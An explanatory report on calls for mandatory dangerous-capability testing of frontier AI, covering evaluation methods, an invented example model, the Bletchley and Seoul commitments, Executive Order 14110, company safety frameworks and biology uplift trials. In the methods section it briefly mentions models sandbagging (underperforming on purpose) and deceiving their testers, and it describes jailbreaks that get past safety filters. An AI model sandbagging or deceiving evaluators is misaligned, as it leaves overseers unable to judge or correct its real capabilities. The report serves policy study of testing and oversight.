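# Calls for Mandatory Testing of Dangerous AI Capabilities since 2024

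## How dangerous-capability tests work and what a law could require

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers run these tests mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They mainly assess whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or act outside human control. Companies began running the tests voluntarily, but since 2024 safety organisations, some legislators and some of the companies themselves have argued that the law should require them. They use the phrase "mandatory testing" for quite different proposals. A rule that requires a company to run tests is very different from one that lets a government stop a release because of the results.

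As of early December 2026, no US federal statute requires these tests, and the accord that the heads of the largest American AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Several bills and drafts in Congress would make the tests mandatory, and three of them would also let the government block a dangerous model, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

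### One model, from threat scenario to release

Suppose a developer has just trained a new model, call it M, and wants to know whether M would help someone make a biological weapon. (M and all its numbers are invented.)

Testing starts with a threat scenario, a description of who might do the harm and how. Developers usually write these with outside specialists, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In M's scenario, a person with some undergraduate biology tries to produce a known pathogen. The specialists look for a bottleneck, a step at which such a person would normally fail. They settle on laboratory work, because a novice can read a protocol but can't tell what went wrong when it fails.

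The testers then replace that step with a harmless procedure that takes similar skills, since they can't have volunteers make a pathogen. They recruit 80 novices. Half get M and the internet, and the other half get only the internet. The gap between the two groups' results is M's uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than with the best alternative.

A trial like this is slow and expensive, and few developers would begin with it. The Frontier Model Forum describes cheaper steps that usually come earlier. Testers can compare a new model with an older one on standard question sets, which takes days. If M did worse in biology than a model already on sale without special protection, they could reasonably stop testing. They can also test for the bottleneck skill directly, which takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Full simulations of a threat cost so much that the Forum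 doubts developers can run one for every model.

Before measuring M's capabilities, testers try to bring out the most it can do, which is called elicitation. They improve the prompts, connect tools, perhaps train M further on the subject, and use a version that rarely refuses requests. How hard they should try depends on the attacker they have in mind, since a well-funded group would try harder than a lone amateur. A capable model gets a low score if testers put in too little effort, or if it deliberately underperforms, which is called sandbagging.

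Suppose 14 of the 40 novices with M finish the procedure (35%), compared with 6 of the 40 without it (15%). The score is then an uplift of 20 percentage points, though with groups this small, chance could account for a good part of the gap.

The developer compares the result with a capability threshold, a preset level of ability at which it has promised stronger protection. Most large developers publish their thresholds in a frontier safety framework, a policy on what they test for and how they respond to the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, reproduces OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology: meaningful help that enables a person with basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat. Someone at the company has to decide whether 20 points is "meaningful", because the definition leaves that open.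 The answer also depends on the baseline. OpenAI measures help against the tools available in 2021, so M's uplift includes whatever earlier chatbots had already made easier. The same model might fall short of the threshold if it were measured against everything a novice can use today.

Suppose the developer decides that M has crossed the danger threshold. As safeguards, it trains M to refuse dangerous requests, filters dangerous questions and answers, limits who gets access, and better protects M's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. Testers then attack the protected version as a criminal would. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) separates this second stage of testing from measuring capability. Perhaps the testers need 60 hours to find a way past the filters, and the developer fixes the flaw in a day. Someone with the authority to block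 the release then weighs the remaining risk and decides whether to release M, offer it to a short list of customers, or hold it back.

### Biology, cyber and autonomy

M's biology trial measured people because the worry was what a person could do with M's help. A cyber test can instead score what M completes by itself. Testers might put M on an isolated network that contains a software flaw, tell it nothing about the flaw, and see whether it finds the flaw, breaks in and reaches a marked file.

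Autonomy tests measure how long M can work and how little help it needs. The testers might give it a research programming task that takes a skilled engineer eight hours, and record how far it gets before somebody has to step in. The result is only indirect evidence about loss of control, since a model able to work alone all day may have no tendency to resist correction.

### Why a score is not an estimate of risk

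A capability score describes what happened in a test. Risk also depends on who is out there, what they want and what else stands in their way. The Frontier Model Forum lists the missing ingredients: the number of potential actors, the likelihood that they pursue harmful goals, and their chance of success in real conditions. A crude version of the sum looks like this:

added harm per year ≈ N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

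N is the number of people who try in a year, p₁ and p₀ are the chances that an attempt succeeds with and without the model, and H is the harm one success does.

M's trial covered one step of an attack. Suppose M gives no help with the other steps, and only 1 person in 100 can complete them. Then M raises the chance of success from 0.15 × 0.01 to 0.35 × 0.01, or from 0.15% to 0.35%. That adds one successful attack every fifty years if ten people try each year, or two a year if a thousand try. The test result is the same in both cases, and further tests of M would not show how many people try. The Forum concedes that researchers have no agreed method for making this kind of estimate and that any answer relies heavily on judgement.

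The trial may overstate the danger because the novices were given a laboratory and a clear goal, both of which a real attacker would have to find. But it could also understate it, since it tested only M and an attacker can combine models. People also find better prompts and tools in the months after a release, sometimes quickly, which is a good reason to set an expiry date for a reassuring result.

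A law that says only "test the model" lets the developer choose which version of M to test. Testing M without safeguards shows what someone could get from it by stealing the weights or breaking through the filters, and therefore how strong the protection needs to be. Testing M as sold shows what a customer can get today. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the guardrails on a released product can hide the limits of its abilities, because a tester who sees M fail can't tell whether it lacked the ability or the safeguards blocked it. They also warn that if developers report only results with the safeguards on, a later jailbreak (a trick that gets round them) would make those reports misleading. Equally, an alarming score from an unprotected version doesn't show that the product is dangerous.

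### Who does the testing

M's developer can test it most thoroughly, because its staff have the weights, the training data and every unprotected version of the model. But they are not independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead on time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most frontier developers keep their testers apart from the people who build the models. This helps somewhat, but both groups still work for the company that wants to launch the model.

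Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have no model of their own to launch, but they generally see only what the developer agrees to show them. Charnock and colleagues divide this access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal numerical values, or the ability to train it further, and white-box access gives a full view of its internal workings. Deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also increases the number of people who could leak the company's secrets. Developers' concern about this is fair, though Charnock and colleagues think controls borrowed from other industries would probably address it.

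Outside evaluators also have little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Developers usually either invite their evaluators or pay them, and so control the terms, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their labs with privileges like those of employees, but Kalkar and colleagues already see tension over what those evaluators may publish. Researchers who probe a model uninvited can lose their access or face legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). *Open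 Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes rigorous outside testing as limited to a handful of well-resourced organisations, so a law that immediately required it for every frontier model would leave all developers relying on the same few evaluators.

Government testers, mainly UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department, can bring classified knowledge of weapons and of how real attackers work. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman sponsoring a bill for compulsory government reviews, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Brundage and colleagues favour a private profession of auditors, partly because they don't want to depend on governments alone for expertise and speed. But they credit both institutes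 with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. UK AISI's few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that government status alone doesn't secure full access. Without a legal right to the model, government testers need the developer's permission, as private testers do.

### Four duties a law could impose

If the law requires only that developers run tests, M's developer could run the trial, file the result showing 20 points of uplift, and release M the same afternoon. Even this weak duty has some effect, because the company can't later claim it didn't know the result.

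A duty to *disclose results* would reveal the 20 points to a regulator or the public. Many developers already publish a system card for each major model, reporting its tests, abilities and risks. Part of the record has to stay confidential, because a full transcript of a biology test may help an attacker. The harder problem is that readers see only the tests the developer chose, run with whatever elicitation it thought sufficient. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld a bad finding.

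A duty to *submit to outside testing* requires the developer to give M to someone else to test. Laws that sound similar can require quite different things. Some require an audit, in which an outsider checks that the company follows its own framework and the law, but an auditor can do that without running the model. Others, such as a California law of September 2026, set up a register of approved evaluators but don't require anyone to hire one.

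The last duty is to *act on the outcome*. The mildest version requires a company to follow its own framework. OpenAI's requires adequate safeguards before release once a model reaches "High", and also during development once it reaches "Critical". In December 2025, METR found that of the twelve companies that had published such policies, nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development. Companies can change these conditions, though, because they set them themselves. A stronger law would set the standard itself, or give an agency or a court the power to block, meaning legal authority to prevent, delay or reverse a release. The gap between a score and a risk would then become a legal problem, because an official who wanted to stop M would have to argue from 20 points of uplift and a guess about the number of attackers, and the company would have every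 reason to dispute that guess.

### Who is covered, and when

The drafters of a mandatory testing law have to decide which developers it covers, who runs the tests, when testing happens, and what follows from a result.

Many laws draw the first line by training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or elementary calculations, that went into training the model. The usual thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token, or word fragment, of training text. If M has 500 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, the sum is

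6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which would bring M under a law that starts at 10²⁵ and leave it outside one that starts at 10²⁶. The appeal for a legislator is that a developer can work this out before training begins, and nobody has to agree on a test first.

Compute is an imperfect measure of a model's ability because better training methods keep getting more out of the same amount. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some companies use a compute figure as a first screen but make exceptions for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences, which can be worrying even when small. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by performance, as any system no more than a year behind the best. This definition tracks danger more closely, but a developer can't be sure whether the rules apply until it has a model to measure. The framework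 behind Anthropic's draft bill combines model size with a financial threshold of more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, as Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This spares universities and start-ups, but it would also exempt a start-up that built a dangerous model.

When to test a model depends on the danger. An amateur with bad intentions can't misuse M until it is widely available, so a biology test shortly before release (a pre-deployment evaluation) may be soon enough. Testing at that point is late if M might act on its own or deceive its testers, or if a foreign intelligence service could steal its weights. Those risks begin during training and grow when the developer uses M inside the company (internal deployment), which can start well before public launch.

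Testing early also has a drawback, because developers keep changing a model until the last days before release. Charnock and colleagues, who want outside evaluators to have more time, acknowledge that after 20 business days the version evaluators tested may differ too much from the one that ships. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore tie every finding to a specific version and have evaluators look again whenever the developer updates it, which would mean almost continuous testing for a product that changes every few weeks.

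## Voluntary promises and one US reporting duty: Bletchley, Seoul and the Biden order

Governments and AI companies made their first large commitments on dangerous-capability testing between October 2023 and May 2024. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which legally required companies to report certain test results to the US government but lasted less than fifteen months. On 1 November, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union issued a joint declaration on AI safety. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within limits. The Seoul promise went furthest, well beyond the order's reporting requirement, but nobody could enforce it.

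### Bletchley: a responsibility to test

The United States and China agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), and New Zealand joined about a year later. The governments accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misused them or failed to control them. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed that companies building unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through safety testing and evaluations.

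The declaration had no means of enforcing that responsibility. The companies were not parties to it, and the governments did no more than "encourage" them to be open about how they measure dangerous capabilities. It set no threshold or deadline and gave no body the job of checking compliance. The governments planned to develop risk-based policies, better testing tools and more public-sector expertise, but each could choose its approach to suit "national circumstances", and none had to require companies to run tests.

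Developers took part in a smaller meeting on the summit's second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of ten countries and the EU met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and several other firms, and recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together. China was not in this group, and cooperation on testing began among far fewer countries than had agreed to the declaration.

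### Seoul: a promise to hold models back

Six months later the companies made their own promises in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces. The sixteen original signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu.

Each company would assess its models' risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. It would publish all of this in a safety framework by the next summit, in France. If no safeguards could keep the risks below the thresholds, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner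 who led the international scientific report on AI safety, particularly welcomed the commitment to halt models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

On paper, this covered all four duties that a testing law could impose. The wording on outside testing was the weakest. Companies would consider external evaluations "as appropriate" and explain how outsiders took part, "if at all". They would publish information about how they carried out the commitments, unless this increased the risk or revealed commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Each company would decide for itself whether these exceptions applied.

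The invented model M produced an uplift of 20 percentage points in its biology trial. Under the Seoul commitments, M's developer should have published a threshold in advance and, if M crossed it and no filter worked, should not have released M. But the developer would have set the threshold, run the trial and judged the filters itself. The companies also reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided they published the change and their reasons. The developer could therefore raise M's threshold after seeing the result, explain why, and release M without breaking the commitments.

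A common threshold would have closed much of this gap. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In December 2025 companies were still using their own thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes two that differ widely. The Emirati company G42 is concerned about a person with only introductory biology, while Microsoft's "high" level starts with someone who has a science or engineering education. The same trial result could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

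### Executive Order 14110: reports with legal force

Congress had passed no law on testing AI models, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which is meant to keep American industry ready to supply the national defence and also lets the president demand information and reports from companies. The Commerce Department later explained its reasoning in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. It said defence suppliers would build advanced models into their products, so officials needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure, and whether an adversary could use them to make weapons. This was a somewhat indirect basis for asking whether a chatbot can help a novice make a pathogen, but it let the government use an existing law to ask about biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks.

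The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies. Companies had to describe their training of large models, how they protected that training, who held the model weights, and how they secured the weights. They also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack or probe a model to find its dangers. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had written guidance on such testing, a company had to report the results of any red-teaming it "has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

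Under the interim wording, a company that had run no biology test had no biology result to report. Once NIST produced its guidance, companies would report how their models performed in tests based on it. This could be read as assuming that they would run such tests, but the order never plainly told them to. The administration seems to have had something stronger in mind for later, because it asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways to regulate models that might help with weapons, including possible "requirements for safety evaluations".

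The duty began at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. M, at 4.5 × 10²⁵, would have escaped it. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the line was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners of large computing clusters had to report too, if the machines could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster could reach the model threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

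if it ran at its theoretical maximum, and in about a month at 40% of that speed. So the government would hear about machines able to train a covered model, as well as about the models.

The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule in September. It estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and that almost no model then in use was large enough to count. Reporting would take about 5,000 hours a year in total, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time at each of fifteen companies.

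If M's developer planned to start training a successor in August with five times the compute, the proposed rule would require it to notify the department by 15 April, because each quarterly notice would cover plans for the next six months. Officials would then send questions about security, the weights and red-team results, and the developer would have 30 days to answer. The government would know about the successor months before training began, much earlier than it could learn anything from a test just before release.

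Officials would have known about the model but might not have seen its test results before release. Suppose the developer finished its biology trial on 20 April of the following year, found a large uplift, and released the successor five days later. The next regular notice would not be due until 15 July. Even if the results had arrived in time, neither the order's reporting section nor the proposed rule required anyone to approve the release or defined what result would be too dangerous. The department would also have kept the answers confidential, so customers and outside researchers would not have seen them.

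| | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul commitments | Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests | A "responsibility" of developers | Yes | No explicit duty |
| Disclose results | Encourages openness about plans to measure dangerous capabilities | Public information, with exceptions | Results go to the government, which keeps them confidential |
| Let outsiders test | No | "As appropriate" | No |
| Hold back a dangerous model | No | Yes, by the company's own thresholds | No |
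| Legal force | None | None | Yes, until January 2025 |

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code. This left the Commerce Department's proposed rule without the order it was meant to carry out. Another president could order similar reports under the same Act, but a successor could cancel them just as quickly. No state law had taken the order's place either, since California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a frontier-safety bill, the same month the department proposed its rule. Federal testing continued through voluntary agreements between developers and the government institute now called CAISI.

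### What the companies published

The deadline for the Seoul frameworks was 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. Several companies published theirs around that time, and in March METR (2025) counted twelve companies with frameworks, though xAI's was still a draft. In December METR counted the same twelve.

Two of the twelve, the coding start-up Magic and the chipmaker NVIDIA, were not among the original sixteen, so ten of the sixteen had done the simplest part of what they promised. It is hard to say how much of this the Seoul summit caused. The August 2024 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies before the summit, so the commitments could have prompted at most nine of the twelve frameworks.

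Four companies joined after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the twenty as having no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. IBM summarised its existing practices but did not address severe risks in a framework, and Samsung published a policy on AI that runs on its devices. The six include all three Chinese signatories, so the companies' frameworks do not match the international breadth that made Bletchley notable.

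Some published frameworks also left out parts of the Seoul text. In METR's December 2025 comparison, only seven of the twelve frameworks described trying to bring out a model's full capabilities during tests. All twelve had provisions for changing the policy, but only six had conditions for halting both release and development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. The Canadian company Cohere had no conditions for halting either, and its framework focused more on risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs than on catastrophes. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", without committing to use them.

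The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, gave a harsher assessment nine days after the deadline. It reported that ten of the original sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment, including Meta, which had published a framework. It found the risk thresholds vague across all the companies. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-minus. These grades are one advocacy group's judgement, and a more lenient reader might have passed several of the companies it failed. METR's simple count, in which eight of twenty signatories had no framework for severe risks, is stronger evidence.

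The commitments set no penalty for lateness, and two nonprofits tracked compliance. The UK government was still adding signatories three days before the deadline, according to its official page on the commitments (2024). India was due to host the next summit in the series on 19 and 20 February 2026, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by the ITU, a United Nations agency. Four days after the summit was due to end, the company with the best compliance grade withdrew the central part of its promise.

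### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. When it revised the policy a year later, it reaffirmed a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". That commitment applied regardless of what others did until Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, made it conditional on their actions.

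Anthropic's reason was competition. It argued that the danger comes from all developers together, so a pause by one removes only part of it. If the others carried on, the least careful firms would set the pace, and the firm that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence policy, which could leave the world worse off. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

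The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic recommends that developers of such AI make a strong case that even users backed by the most capable states could not cause a catastrophe with the model or its stolen weights. For its own part, Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security, closer monitoring inside the company, and published reports. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

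Two promises to delay remain. Anthropic will hold back a model of this research-automating kind if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that every rival at that level can show it has contained catastrophic risk. If a careless rival were three months behind, neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would have no significant lead and not all of its competitors would be safe. Pressure to skip precautions would also be greatest in that situation.

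The change is open to several objections. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause regardless of them mattered only because they might one day make it hard to keep. The company also judges for itself how far ahead it is and how safe its rivals are. If every developer reasons this way, each can cite the others as its excuse, and none will ever pause. Anthropic's argument also holds only if its continued presence at the frontier reduces the danger by more than its own models add, and a company is poorly placed to judge this about itself.

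It also assumes that a pause would not influence anyone else. A leading developer that stopped work and published the test result behind its decision might change what its rivals or a government were willing to do. Nobody has tried this under the conditions Anthropic describes, so it is hard to be confident either way.

Anthropic gave up part of its promise to act on dangerous results, but it changed the policy openly and agreed to disclose more about those results. It promised a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally. If a report relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same danger anyway, Anthropic's board and a separate trust that oversees the company must approve it. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers models that automate research and the public version leaves out important information.

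In April the company added that it might pause in other circumstances too. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, it "would strongly consider pausing" even where neither promise applies. No outsider could show that Anthropic had failed to consider a pause, so this adds reassurance but not much commitment. Version 3.0 set the trigger for the surviving promises at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic revised that definition in April and again in July, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

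None of this broke the Seoul commitments, at least formally. They allowed a company to change its approach if it published the change and the reasons for it, and Anthropic published both.

### From the record to a law

Anthropic's policy describes the best arrangement as one in which third parties oversee all relevant developers and decide whether their arguments for safety are adequate, possibly through national regulation. The company later proposed legislation of its own. As in other industries, a safety measure that would put any firm acting alone at too great a disadvantage may become practical if its competitors have to take it too. Under a common rule, the careless rival three months behind would also have to stop, and Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge would mostly disappear.

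The record offers good support for a legal duty to publish safety frameworks, but weaker support for letting a government block a release. Eight of twenty signatories produced no framework for severe risks, several years of summits did not change that, and a statute with a deadline and a fine would be a fairly simple remedy. On blocking releases, companies backed away from their promises before anyone had tested them, and the record contains no example of a company releasing a model it believed exceeded its own limit. A power to block also needs a standard for what is too dangerous. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations would settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a regulator would face the same problem with less access to the models.

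National borders also limit the argument. A federal statute could restrain OpenAI and Google, but it would have much less power over Zhipu or Minimax. Anthropic's point about careless competitors would then apply to careless countries, which is presumably why the company asks governments, in its policy, to harmonise their rules.

Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that it produced the methods any law would use. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic tried it out that September. Within about two years, California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both called for developers to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Even the Biden order depended on tests companies had already designed and run.

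The companies also learned from their mistakes. Anthropic first promised a comprehensive assessment at least every three months, but found that its teams were rushing evaluations instead of improving them, so it changed the interval to six months. It also dropped its requirements to reserve 1% of compute for elicitation and to keep a sixfold safety margin, because such specifics could become outdated. If Congress had made the 2023 policy law, companies might still be following those rules.

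This is a good argument against putting test procedures in a statute, but a weaker one for leaving them to the companies, because an agency can also revise its rules and has no model to sell. Anthropic was free to revise its own procedures, and it decided by itself both to fix a bad testing schedule and to withdraw its pledge to pause.

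## Biology: precautionary safeguards and a laboratory trial

In May 2025, Anthropic applied the stricter biological safeguards in its framework to a product for the first time, and OpenAI did the same under its own framework two months later. Both companies acted without having shown that their models were dangerous, because they could not rule it out. Over the same summer, researchers in a Massachusetts laboratory tested whether models of that generation help novices with hands-on biology work and found no clear benefit.

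### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It had released every earlier model under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and defending its weights against opportunistic thieves. It designed ASL-3 to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Its policy required moving up a level if a model reached a capability threshold or if Anthropic had not yet established that the model was far enough below one.

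That second condition applied to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stronger protection, but had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 did. It applied ASL-3 safeguards anyway, partly to practise running them before they became essential. Opus 4 was the first model to get these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

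Anthropic had run about ten kinds of biological test. A summary of its *System card* lists trials with human participants, probing by experts, and question sets on virology and general laboratory work. One trial measured how much the models helped people with acquiring a biological weapon. Scores were 2.53 times as high with Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4, according to a comparison of such studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

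Those ratios were reported without a statistical test of whether chance could explain them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. In a study that small, one unusually able person can shift the result considerably. The trial was a reason for Anthropic to worry, but not proof of danger.

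For customers, the main change was the addition of classifiers, separate programs that monitor questions and answers and block a narrow class of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic mostly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are techniques for reliably getting long, multi-step help with weapons. It did not try to block every widely available fact. It offered a bounty to people who found ways past the classifiers, and warned that the classifiers might sometimes affect legitimate questions.

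Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, so that staff have time to notice someone copying a large file. The company said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI classed as "High" for biological risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But OpenAI's earlier models were already close to the threshold and each new one was slightly better, so a company that judged each small step separately could cross the threshold without noticing.

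The test results were mixed. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the agent scored higher than OpenAI's other models but below 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with PhDs. On a private set of questions about the unwritten know-how of making biological weapons, it beat the 80th-percentile expert (63%) but not the experts' consensus (80%). On 350 virology questions, it did no better than earlier models, though even the much older GPT-4o had beaten the average human score of 40%.

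Access to the web made the clearest difference. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, gave the agent ten very hard questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. However, SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison would favor almost any new model.

The agent also seems to have changed while SecureBio was testing it. It began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of working through long searches, and on two sets of questions its scores fell below o3's. Testers who started a little later might have reported a weaker model.

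OpenAI also asked seven outside experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that rarely refused requests. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They expected it to help graduate students with laboratory experience in particular, but said beginners would still need practical skill and judgement. Its mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

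OpenAI turned on the safeguards it had prepared for "High" models. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company's caution and its continuous monitoring. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* lists a bounty programme for biological risks. Another *ChatGPT Agent*, from an individual's website called AI Safety Claims Analysis, criticised OpenAI for not saying whether it met its own security standard for such models, and said the standard was too vague for outsiders to check in any case. OpenAI later gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same classification, for the same reason.

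### The Virology Capabilities Test

The most striking score of this period came from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of practical questions that virologists with PhDs wrote and checked. Many are about what went wrong in an experiment. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the test has 279 questions, 172 of them with images, and that it covers methods with both peaceful and harmful uses but leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

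Zhang and colleagues report that each question offers 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true one. The human experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look up anything, but could not ask a colleague or a chatbot.

The experts averaged 22.1% and o3 scored 43.8%, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*. o3 beat 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialities. Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, and found that the best score on the text-only questions had risen more than fourfold.

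All-or-nothing marking exaggerates the gap between o3 and the experts. Take a question with six statements, and suppose for simplicity that a person judges each one independently, with probability q of being right. The chance of a fully correct answer is q⁶, and

0.78⁶ ≈ 0.23 and 0.87⁶ ≈ 0.43

So someone who judges 78% of statements correctly would score about as well as the virologists, and someone who judges 87% correctly would score about as well as o3. That is a real lead over specialists, but "twice as good as a virologist" overstates it. Strict marking makes some sense because one wrong choice can ruin an experiment. The VCT also measures only the quality of advice, since nobody has to carry it out.

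### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such advice helps people do the laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

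The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions, and the assessors did not know which group a sample came from. The funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

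The comparison therefore depends on nine people. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost identical, and three more would have turned a 21% deficit into a 38% advantage. The ratio of the two rates is

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79

with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% is the true rate without AI, that interval covers anything from about 1 success among the 77 to about 13.

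Hong and colleagues had planned for about 14 people to succeed without AI and 31 with it, far more than did. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would have missed a tripling about a quarter of the time.

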